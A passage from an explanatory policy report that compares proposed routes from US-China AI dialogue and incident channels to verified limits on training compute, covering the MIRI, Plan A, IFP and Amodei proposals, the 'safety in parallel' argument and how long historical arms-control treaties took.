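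The dialogue does not seem to have quietened demands for limits in the United States either. Days after the Shenzhen talks, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said it could not wait until 2027, according to VOA. But she is only one legislator, and weaker demand elsewhere would be hard to detect. Critics would have better evidence if an official rejected a particular limit on the grounds that the dialogue already dealt with the problem. The nearest example so far is the American delegates' use of the Shenzhen talks at the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons.

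## Which paths from dialogue to verified AI limits are proposed?

Washington and Beijing have not said what should come after the incident channel. Outside government, several groups have published step-by-step plans that end in a verified limit or at least keep one possible. The groups agree on many measures, such as tracking chips and inspecting data centres, but disagree about whether governments should stop the riskiest work before or after developing good ways to check one another.

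### Six stages from a declaration to a cap

The fullest gradual sequence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation. Its researchers believe that developers are not on course to ensure the safety of superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The cap is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation. The draft would also restrict research on better training methods and forbid anyone to keep more than 16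 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

An appendix imagines how governments might get there.

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They rule out certain uses and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and election systems. Both countries start to track chips and research, share limited data, fund early work on verification and sound out other governments.
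2. Senior officials set up secure lines of communication. Once a year, each government confidentially describes its most consequential AI systems to the other, including what they can do, the hardware they run on and the location and capacity of its data centres, but not the models themselves. Each also gives notice of training runs and deployments above an agreed size. Other countries begin to disclose similar data voluntarily, and researchers build prototype verification tools.
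3. The United States and China lead negotiations on the cap, the monitoring of chips and the restrictions on research. They test methods of checking how chips are used.
4. The agreement takes effect, including the ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP.
5. Governments use the time to work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, including misuse, economic upheaval and how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.
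6. Once they have solutions, they allow superintelligence and keep the safety arrangements in place.

Scher and colleagues call this "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". But elsewhere they say governments could start several of the early measures immediately, including hotlines between American and Chinese officials and sharing the locations of large data centres.

The two governments have already departed from this order by announcing the incident channel, which belongs to the second stage, without the first stage's promise on cyberattacks. The omission may not matter much, since such a promise, like the UN's cyber norm on infrastructure, would arguably still allow dormant malware. A rival would learn more from notices of training runs, because each notice reveals a plan.

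The hardest move is from the second stage to the third, when governments go from mostly disclosing information to negotiating away a technology that both regard as decisive. The scenario includes no reason for them to do this, no date, and no test that the disclosures must pass. As Downs and colleagues argued about arms control, a government that keeps an easy promise has not shown that it would keep a demanding one. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and they expect it to come from leaders who understand the danger. Shared data might help persuade those leaders, but a serious accident might persuade them sooner. The stages are therefore more useful for listing what a treaty would need than for explaining how governments would come to want one.

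The scenario also leaves out what happens if one of the early stages fails. But once the draft agreement is in force, members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or air strikes on data centres. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its large groups of chips.

The United States and China could each veto inspections of suspected sites on their own territory, because every inspection would need the consent of all members of an executive council, and these two countries would be its first members. The Stockholm Document of 1986 gave European states no such right of refusal. Each country would still have its own intelligence, but threatening to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is a poor substitute for inspecting them.

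### Plan A: pause first, then work out the rules

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, puts a stop much earlier. The group writes detailed scenarios of AI's future and calls this one, Plan A, "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group recommends a deal among all the major powers to avoid a race to superintelligence.

In the scenario, several shocks like the one Mythos caused convince a US president, in 2028 or 2029, that the race is out of control. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country then declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world pauses new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a rushed, crude stopgap deal that governments develop into a robust regime.

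A pause on training can come before detailed rules because it is easier to verify. Inspectors need to know only whether a data centre is training models, not how much training it has done or for what purpose. During the pause, data centres could still run finished models for customers, a process called inference.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes the verification in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them all to data centres both can audit. He says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready, and that the project's forecasters expect to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the cost of the initial hardware as a few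 billion dollars, after which monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

When training resumes, developers must publish their research methods, and the two governments raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same rate. They stop again in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, and continue to superintelligence in 2040 only because they believe they have made it safe.

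The planners give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe even if it does. According to 80,000 Hours, he has changed his mind about how it should begin and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese developers build on American progress. Kydd's model of reassurance offers another reason. A law that slowed American companies would give Beijing better evidence of American intentions than attendance at a dialogue, since a government determined to win the race would not pass it.

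### What if the pause breaks down?

The world would keep building data centres under Plan A, so it could end up worse off than before if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo suggests that governments might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power by then. A training run that would have taken 100 days before the deal might take ten days, or one.

The planners want each country to put its new data centres where its rival could seize them, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the deal failed, each owner would destroy its chips rather than lose them. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* adds that American chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. It also explains why some people worry more than others about a breakdown. If the race is already 99 per cent likely to end in extinction, speeding it up can hardly make things worse, but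 if the risk is 10 per cent, a failed deal could raise it a lot. People who share the same doubts about treaties may therefore disagree about Plan A because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

A failed pause could also waste support that would be hard to win back. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a pause can use up political will and a country's lead over its rivals without making AI safer. Its writer still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

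A more basic objection is that Plan A provides no way to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* takes an example from the scenario, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards a model that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators consider the model safe, but American regulators want it banned. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. The critic argues that agreements exist to narrow this kind of bargaining, and that neither government would sign one that had no steps between a quarrel and the destruction of its data centres. A member of the project replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present situation, and that he would welcome a better procedure.

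The critic has the better argument here, and soft measures could help fill the gap. Officials who had spent several years handling small incidents through a channel might have settled what counts as evidence before a dispute reached the presidents.

Inspection would not keep a dissatisfied government in an AI agreement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give a state a reason to stay as technology, leaders and relative power change. Russia's exit from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, after years of inspections, supports his point.

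### Build the means to check, and decide later

Another group of proposals would prepare for a limit without committing anyone to it. In a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were worried mainly about AI systems taking over the research that produces better AI, which could make progress much faster and harder to supervise.

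The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found the letter's case uncertain but serious enough to justify preparation. It complained that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims and that "pacing" could mean almost anything. IFP proposed a conditional version, in which the government would specify which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to shift chips and staff towards safety research or getting existing AI into wider use. Progress might still be faster than it is today, so this would not necessarily be a cap.

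Six of IFP's 23 recommendations concern verification, and work on them could begin without China. A consortium of government and industry would run test sites and prize competitions and coordinate efforts to build a fully verifiable data centre. Defence and science agencies would fund research, and intelligence agencies would learn to monitor foreign computing from outside. Another recommendation is to use the US-China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures.

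This plan has an advantage over the six stages, because most of its work would be useful even if no treaty followed. But IFP also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead and give Washington more time and leverage. Chinese officials would probably object, as they did in Geneva in 2024. A lead might persuade Beijing to accept a limit that froze the competition, or equally that joint verification was a way to keep China behind.

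In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed three steps, starting with companies, the Indian news agency ANI reported. Independent evaluators would work inside AI developers, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would then cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Resident evaluators could give a government better information than a company's own reports, and some of them might later become treaty inspectors. The second step is harder because it requires every leading company to take part, and competitors who agree to slow down may violate competition law.

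### Prohibit superintelligence first

Some campaigners would reverse the usual order and begin with a ban. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly backed the idea. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus. Scher and colleagues quote this condition and offer their draft as one way to put such a ban into practice. MIRI shares the campaigners' aim but makes the ban the fourth of its six stages.

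The Plan A team takes seriously the option of a full stop, which it calls Plan S. In its preferred version, governments first halt advances in frontier AI capabilities, then spend several years planning before advances resume. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the choice between Plan A and Plan S depends on how long a deal would last and whether more capable AI would help researchers make later systems safe. The team expects that even a well-run Plan S could collapse within about a decade, and it wants to use the time before then to make progress on safety.

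A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement suggested making a collapse of the deal less dangerous by dismantling the industry that produces advanced chips and many of the chips themselves. The commenter guessed that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, giving governments time to renew the deal. A member of the AI Futures Project thought this might be at least as good as Plan A, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 hidden chips would matter more in a world with few other chips.

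*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, also aims at a treaty against superintelligence and begins with a phase called Safety. *Local detours on a narrow path* objects that the plan misjudges how a one-party state such as China works. A proposal that starts with the ban is especially vulnerable to this objection because it has no earlier stage in which its planners could discover that they had misunderstood one of the two governments whose cooperation they most need.

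### What moves each plan forward?

| Proposal | First step | Work on verification | What starts the next stage | If a stage fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRI's six stages** | Joint declaration by the two leaders | Research in stage one, prototypes in stage two, tests in stage three | No trigger named | Nothing specified before the agreement, then sanctions or force |
| **Plan A** | Declared computing power and a pause in training | Basic checks for the pause, fuller monitoring within a year or two | Repeated shocks, then a negotiated regime, then evidence of safety | Each side's new data centres are destroyed |
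| **IFP** | Company transparency and stronger government agencies | At once, before any agreement | A research threshold, not yet set | Much of the preparation keeps its value |
| ***Pacing the Frontier* letter** | US support for an international effort | Part of the first step | No trigger in its request | Nothing specified in its request |
| **Amodei's three steps** | Evaluators inside companies | Inside companies first | Agreement by other companies, then by governments | A company can continue with the first step alone |
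| **Superintelligence statement** | Prohibition | Not covered | Scientific consensus and public support, for lifting the ban only | Not covered |

Neither MIRI's stages nor the employees' letter includes a trigger, which is a practical weakness. A government could exchange data for twenty years under MIRI's second stage and refuse to discuss a cap without breaking any promise. The talks on autonomous weapons have already lasted more than a decade on similar terms. Plan A's trigger, a shock, is more realistic, since alarm over Mythos did bring Washington back to talks, but nobody can schedule a shock or be sure that leaders will draw the right lesson from it. A threshold like the one IFP wants would be firmer once set, though governments would still argue about whether a particular system had crossed it.

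Past negotiations have used two other kinds of trigger. One is a date, which helped to produce the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and the complete test ban in 1996. The other is a promise to use the results of a trial, which Washington and Moscow made before the nuclear measurements of 1988. MIRI's third stage could include a similar promise. For instance, the two governments might agree to write a monitoring method into the treaty if it caught nine out of ten staged violations in a test data centre. As in 1988, they would probably agree only if they already leaned towards a limit.

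### From an incident channel to a compute cap

Before the incident channel could support a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on each training run, governments would need to add roughly the following.

| Addition | What it would provide | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **1. An agreed definition of an incident, and a duty on companies to report at home** | Warnings that do not depend on a company's goodwill | What either side is planning |
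| **2. Notice of large training runs, with a common way to count FLOP** | A view of declared plans | Whether the notices are complete |
| **3. Lists of data centres and chips** | A check on whether the notices are plausible | Whether the lists are true |
| **4. Inspectors and cameras at declared sites** | A count of the chips there | Whether there are other sites |
| **5. Production and sales records, satellite images and electricity data** | Leads on missing chips | What the declared chips are doing |
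| **6. Monitoring of how chips are used** | Evidence of whether a site is training a model | How to settle a disagreement about that evidence |
| **7. Surprise inspections and a procedure for disputes** | A way to test a suspicion | What follows a proven breach |
| **8. The cap, an agreed response to breaches and a way to revise the limit** | A verified limit | Whether both sides will go on wanting it |

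The second and third additions need only officials and paperwork, but they still carry risks. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose what to bomb. The list may also be embarrassing. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million advanced chips into China despite American export controls. Beijing could not give an honest total without admitting to the smuggled chips, so Washington might have to promise not to punish anyone for chips that China declared. Under a cap that is the same for everyone, each side also has a reason to declare too few chips, whereas the percentage cuts discussed earlier reward a government for declaring too many.

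The fourth addition could come soonest after that, because it needs only access, as Scher and Thiergart found. But a chip count is of limited use when the cap is this low. Suppose a site has 50,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, and its owner says they are all serving customers. Together they could reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations in about five and a half hours. If the owner secretly diverted only 1,000 of them to training, the run would reach the cap in less than twelve days, and the inspectors' count would still be correct.

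A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore cannot work without the sixth addition. *Article VII*, from an online version of MIRI's draft, lists much the same methods that Baker and colleagues surveyed. These methods need the most development, so governments would have to start work on them well before they reached the sixth addition.

The fifth addition deals with chips that inspectors never see. Suppose a country has a million chips and hides 1.5 per cent of them, the share that Plan A's forecasters expect to go undetected. Those 15,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under 19 hours. The country could easily break a cap this low in secret, but the first breach would gain it little because developers passed that scale years ago. A run a thousand times larger would take the same chips more than two years, giving the other side's intelligence services longer to find them. That margin will shrink as training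 methods improve, which is one reason MIRI's draft also restricts research.

Even with all of this equipment, according to Friedman, the two sides would have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules for classifying activities, the standards of evidence and each other's willingness not to use inspections for spying. A trial at one data centre could test the hardware and the inspectors. Only the seventh addition, a procedure for disputes, really addresses disagreements about classification and evidence, and Plan A leaves that procedure to the two presidents.

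None of the first seven additions limits what anyone may build. Two governments could adopt all seven and refuse the eighth. They would then have a verified confidence-building measure, as European states did after Stockholm, but no verified limit.

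## Why do some want AI dialogue without binding limits as its aim?

Several American specialists on China welcome the new dialogue with Beijing but would not use it to negotiate limits. They doubt that either government would accept limits soon and fear that pursuing them would spoil technical talks that could make AI safer in the meantime.

### Safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He argues that each government will reduce the dangers of AI as far as it thinks its own security requires, whatever the other does, so the most important decisions are domestic. Leading scientists in both countries also don't yet know how to keep more capable systems safe. He therefore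 thinks an agreement to take the same precautions would be worth less than each country getting better at building AI safely.

In talks, officials could share what they have learned about new threats and about how to test whether a model can, for example, discover a new pathogen or escape its operators' control. American researchers have worked on these questions for longer, while Chinese regulators have more experience of making companies register and test their models. Each side would also learn what precautions the other takes. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions tend to assume there are none, which gives them a reason to hurry.

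These talks do not require trust. Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously may not mean it, but Sheehan thinks their American counterparts can often tell from a long conversation whether they have worked on it. He is right to claim only that the talks build confidence in the other side's understanding. A government determined to win the race would also employ people who understand the dangers, so their expertise reveals little about its intentions.

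An invented example shows the limits of self-interest. Suppose a safeguard costs a country 2 and spares it 3 in expected damage from its own models. The country will adopt it whatever its rival does, just as the United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did. Now suppose the safeguard costs 4 and spares each country 3, because an accident would cross borders. A country that adopts it alone loses 1. If both adopt it, each spends 4 and avoids 6 in damage, for a gain of 2. But each would gain 3 by leaving the safeguard to the other, so parallel action cannot deliver it.

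Technical talks could change that result. If an exchange of methods cut the cost of the safeguard from 4 to 2.5, each country would adopt it on its own. This is probably the best argument for Sheehan's approach, but it does not extend to slowing down. A country that slows down mainly gives up its lead, and sharing methods does not reduce that loss.

There is some evidence that governments and companies already act in parallel. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. The example also weakens the case for talks a little, since Washington and Beijing held no official AI talks between late 2024 and 2026.

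### An exchange instead of a negotiation

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) draw stricter rules from Sheehan's idea. They want specialists from the relevant agencies to meet often and describe how they assess and reduce risks, without trading concessions. Their first topics would be cyberattacks, the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and failures such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. They reject Chris McGuire's suggestion that the talks seek some constraints on both countries' AI, and they think Paul Triolo's proposal to define red lines in the next phase expects too much. They write that the parties should not aim for a treaty "or even shared norms".

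Their model is the 2024 Lima statement on human control over nuclear weapons. As they see it, Biden and Xi negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but neither made his adherence depend on the other's. Such a statement makes an existing policy public, which may make the policy harder to drop, but it cannot stop a government from doing what it wants.

American officials have since moved in this direction. The Straits Times reported that Bessent announced an exchange of testing methods in November. The exchange is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander asked for in July.

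A May 2026 paper from RAND, a US research institute, leaves the purpose of cooperation more open. It assumes that the United States benefits from keeping future engagement with China possible and proposes five lines of effort for doing so, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026). On that premise, Washington can prepare for closer cooperation without deciding now whether it will ever want limits.

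Even technical exchanges can reveal sensitive information. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a test of whether a model can assist a cyberattack could also help someone train a model to do it. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases led to more efficient designs. Sheehan would accept some leakage, and would want even an adversary to have a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. He does not explain how officials would estimate those percentages before sharing the technique. Where the details seemed too risky to share, he would hold broader discussions of testing instead. Singer is stricter and would withhold any specialised knowledge of biology and the prompts that extract sensitive data.

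### Why leave limits out?

The first reason is that a negotiation over limits could turn into one about chips, which the Chinese delegation raised early in the 2024 Geneva talks. Singer opposes any deal in which Washington eases chip export controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. Sheehan objects that advanced AI safety is a complicated problem that keeps changing, so a government that works on it only as a concession will do it badly. He would walk away if Chinese officials wanted only such a deal. McGuire, who favours tighter export controls, also wants them kept out of the safety talks.

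Leaving chips out is sensible for an exchange about testing, but it makes a compute cap harder to reach. China could hardly declare all its chips without some understanding about the smuggled ones, and it would have less reason to accept a cap if Washington refused to discuss the restriction China most wants removed.

Chinese suspicion is another reason. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studied the dialogue as a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, warns that Beijing may see proposals such as Plan A as a covert attempt to contain its rise. China seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating while it is behind, and he thinks this race is a better guide to its behaviour on AI than the arms control treaties are. MacCarthy and Schonander expect a similar reaction if American officials use the talks to press China to restrict its open-source models, which anyone can download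 and modify. Chinese companies rely on these models to spread their technology at home and abroad.

The third reason is that Washington wants to stay ahead in AI. On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A government that takes this position publicly is unlikely to agree to a cap, however well its officials prepare one.

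Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also identifies a practical difficulty, an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models, but companies cooperate voluntarily and it cannot stop a release. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary, classified review of models' cyber abilities, in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access before release. In Beijing, the foreign ministry conducts the diplomacy but cannot direct the regulators, planners and security agencies that a limit would involve. Asia Society therefore expects at least a year or two of work to produce a mixture of technical channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures, rather than a single arms control treaty.

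Both governments lack the agencies to enforce a binding limit, so one agreed tomorrow might go unenforced. This is a weaker argument against aiming for a limit, because deciding to negotiate one could give both governments a reason to create those agencies.

### What Chinese officials and experts ask for

Chinese leaders speak more warmly of cooperation than Trump does, but in general terms. One example is the state news agency Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Daily Jagran reports that Xi told an audience in Shanghai in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also warned that unequal access to AI could cause new injustices. Beijing can reconcile these aims with shared safety rules more easily than with a cap that leaves China behind.

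In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, complains that Washington increasingly treats AI as a contest to win and asks it to stop viewing every question in terms of containment. The centre has held 14 rounds of unofficial AI talks with the Brookings Institution since 2019. Xiao proposes more expert dialogue, better channels for reporting major incidents, joint discussion of safety testing, and confidence-building measures on military AI and cyber stability, none of which is a binding limit.

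Sun Chenghao is more cautious about military matters, where secrecy, distrust and the difficulty of verification are obstacles. He would deepen principles the two countries already share before attempting substantive military dialogue or technical cooperation. He suggests asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle, and studying each step in a nuclear decision to identify red lines both sides could accept.

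Sun agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander, who wrote for Brookings, that binding limits should wait, but they disagree about where to begin. MacCarthy and Schonander want to start with technical practice and make no effort to produce shared norms. Sun wants to start with principles on military AI, though for civilian uses he favours common ways of classifying and assessing risks. An American delegation made up only of engineers could again face diplomats who had come to discuss principles.

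### What former negotiators expect

Kimmel published a small poll in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. He asked two groups of experts to rate twelve possible topics for an official US-China dialogue on AI safety. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other was six people from AI safety or Track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between experts from both countries.

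They scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that a government dialogue could lead to meaningful progress) and value (the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

| | Former US officials (7) | Track II and AI safety participants (6) |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of the topics** | Broadly agreed that cooperation was valuable | Agreed, and saw the topics as more urgent |
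| **Feasibility** | Above 50 per cent for only two topics: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software | Higher on nearly every topic |

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were AI's potential to help people make weapons of mass destruction or explosives, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. He thinks the first three ranked high because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align.

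The poll is too small to be strong evidence. With seven people in a group, one person who changes a score by two points moves the average by almost 0.3. Kimmel also found the former officials among his own professional contacts, and the others through contacts and referrals. He doesn't explain how he turned scores from 1 to 5 into percentages, though "50 per cent" presumably means the midpoint of 3. Nor did he ask participants to rate whether a dialogue should aim at binding limits. Still, people who had negotiated with Chinese officials expected less than people who had mostly talked to Chinese experts. If the former officials doubted that talks could make progress on ten of the twelve topics, they would presumably doubt a cap even more.

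### The case against talking at all

Some Americans think even a dialogue is a mistake. They argue that talks encourage Washington to accommodate Beijing, that China gives up little while long negotiations delay changes it dislikes, and that any agreement would constrain the United States more because China would not keep its side. Kimmel and CNAS (2026) both present these arguments in order to answer them.

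Their main example is the 2015 promise by both governments not to steal trade secrets through hacking to help their companies. Whether a hack broke the promise depended on whether the government behind it had intended to give its firms an advantage, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Hotlines have failed as well. When the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart during the spy balloon crisis of 2023, the Chinese military did not connect the call.

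These failures are better evidence against relying on Chinese promises than against talking. CNAS answers that diplomacy can also deliver firm warnings about how the United States would respond to particular acts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* adds that staying away does not reduce the risk and lets others write the frameworks without Americans. Sheehan's version of dialogue avoids part of the objection because it asks for no promises that China could break. But it does not address the risk of leaking technical knowledge, and a hotline is of little use if one side ignores it in a crisis, whatever the aim of the talks.

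### Does this position reject the stepping-stone view?

| Who | What talks should do now | Where binding limits fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Sheehan** | Improve each side's safety work and its awareness of the other's | A bonus |
| **MacCarthy and Schonander** | Exchange technical practice without bargaining | Not an aim, though talks might "eventually" cover red lines |
| **Kimmel** | Share information, then move towards closer cooperation | Treaties unlikely soon, but talks can prepare for "more ambitious arrangements" |
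| **Asia Society** | Connect expert bodies and agree narrow confidence-building measures | No single treaty expected from the present process |

None of them denies that soft measures can lead to limits. Sheehan says a modest start could lay a more solid foundation than an ambitious one. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines after confidence-building had restored a minimum of trust. They expect limits to be out of reach for now, and they argue that demanding limits would damage the talks. This second point is a kind of stepping-stone argument, in which governments get further by not announcing where they might end up.

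In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, published on the same day as the Brookings article, MacCarthy (2026) described a more ambitious goal. A neutral body would set standards for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and authorised auditors would test models against them before release. The United States could forbid cloud providers and websites from hosting foreign open-source models that had not passed. He calls information-sharing in the dialogue a first step towards this system. Each government could impose these binding rules on companies without a treaty. The rules would govern which models reach the market but would not limit what either government builds for itself.

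The tactical claim has some historical support. East-West talks aimed directly at cutting troops failed for 16 years, while the Helsinki measures expanded to include inspections. Governments also bargain harder over a voluntary text once they expect it to become law, as they did over autonomous weapons.

But the Stockholm inspections came out of a hard negotiation, in which each state accepted foreign inspectors because the others did too. The nuclear tests of 1988 also required a bargain over methods and access. A rule that neither side may make its conduct depend on the other's would have ruled out both. Governments can exchange advice on testing models in parallel, but they will seldom open a secret data centre to a rival without the right to visit the rival's in return. Sheehan's approach leaves room for such a bargain later. MacCarthy and Schonander would send regulatory cooperation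 to a separate forum, which someone would have to create.

### Could modest aims become permanent?

Kimmel lists several reasons why either government might want to "talk but do nothing". It might want something to announce after a difficult summit, a reputation as a responsible power, or a way to stall binding agreements. A dialogue that doesn't aim for binding limits suits such a government because nobody can accuse it of failing to reach them. MacCarthy and Schonander make this easier by postponing red lines until trust has recovered. They don't say who would judge that it had, so a government that never wanted red lines could always say it was too soon.

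The talks may not be displacing binding limits for now, since Trump has ruled out controls and Chinese experts are not asking for a cap. The danger is that a new leader or a serious accident later makes a limit possible and nobody has prepared one. Each government could reduce that danger by researching verification on its own, which fits both self-interest and RAND's aim of keeping options open. This research would not replace joint trials, but it would give engineers something to test in them.

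Sheehan admits that safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops, and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. He does not say what would count as insufficient, but the two governments could agree on some signs in advance. For example, it would be hard to argue that the approach was working if, after two years, their experts had never compared tests for the same dangerous ability and nobody had used the incident channel during a serious accident.

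## Is a step-by-step approach too slow for AI?

If safety in parallel proved insufficient, governments' ability to change course quickly would depend partly on how long it takes to move from an easy first step to a signed limit. In the cases covered so far, this took between 46 days and 20 years, and three subjects still have no signed limit.

### How long did earlier limits take?

| First step | Signed limit | Interval | Final negotiation |
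|---|---|---|---|
| **Moscow-Washington hotline, June 1963** | Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 46 days | 3 weeks |
| **Vienna Convention on ozone, March 1985** | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 2 years 6 months | 9 months |
| **Agreement on joint nuclear measurements, December 1987** | Protocol on checking the 150-kiloton limit, June 1990 | 2 years 6 months | Alongside the trial |
| **Climate convention, June 1992** | Kyoto Protocol, December 1997 | 5 years 6 months | 2 years 8 months |
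| **Air pollution convention, November 1979** | Sulphur protocol, July 1985 | 5 years 8 months | 16 months from the Ottawa pledges |
| **Helsinki Final Act, August 1975** | CFE Treaty, November 1990 | 15 years 3 months | 20 months |
| **Seismic expert group, 1976** | Complete test ban, 1996 | 20 years | 2 years 8 months |
| **First agreed UN expert report on cyber operations, 2010** | None | 16 years so far | None |
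| **Guiding principles on autonomous weapons, 2019** | None | 7 years so far | None |
| **Bletchley declaration on frontier AI, November 2023** | None | 3 years so far | None |

These cases are only roughly comparable. The three environmental conventions were legally binding from the start, though they set no limits. The 1990 protocol added inspection rights to a limit the two countries had signed in 1974. The intervals also depend heavily on the starting date. Counting from the Stockholm Document of 1986, the CFE Treaty took just over four years. The 46 days between the hotline and the test ban exclude five years of earlier talks.

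Final negotiations usually took up only a small part of the time between the first confidence-building measures and a binding treaty. The CFE Treaty took 20 months to negotiate, about 11 per cent of the time since Helsinki, and for most of the rest of that time Moscow did not want the cuts. But these figures leave out failed negotiations. Earlier talks on troop cuts in Central Europe lasted 16 years without producing a treaty, and when a government negotiates without wanting a result, the time spent on talks is in effect also time spent waiting.

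The early steps therefore probably caused less delay than the totals suggest. A soft measure delays a binding limit only if governments that are ready to agree to the limit wait for the measure to finish first. The Reagan administration wanted something similar when it insisted on fixing the old test treaties before discussing new ones. But in 1975, nobody was postponing a treaty on tanks to try out advance notice of military exercises.

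### What can a crisis speed up?

Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a severe threat can bring quick cooperation, even between rivals. The hotline agreement came about eight months after the Cuban crisis, and the test ban about nine. Negotiators in Moscow settled the text of the ban in ten days in July 1963, which was possible because they had left out underground tests and so avoided the dispute over inspectors. After 11 September, the UN Security Council took 17 days to order every state to suppress the financing of terrorism, but the order did not require any permanent member to give up a weapon.

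The closest precedent for an AI incident channel followed the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 26 April 1986. Five months later, governments adopted a legally binding convention that requires members to warn others of an accident whose radiation could cross borders. The Soviet Union signed it at once, but the convention does not limit any country's reactors.

Only one crisis agreement of this kind was reached quickly and included both a limit and inspectors. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. By 14 September the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and the last of the chemicals Syria had declared left the country the following June. The plan moved quickly because a treaty, a trained inspectorate and a credible threat of American air strikes already existed. But Syria had not declared everything, and inspectors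 later concluded that its air force had used sarin again in 2017.

A crisis can produce a warning system or a partial ban within months, but a verified limit on AI would take longer unless inspectors were already trained.

### How much time do the forecasts allow?

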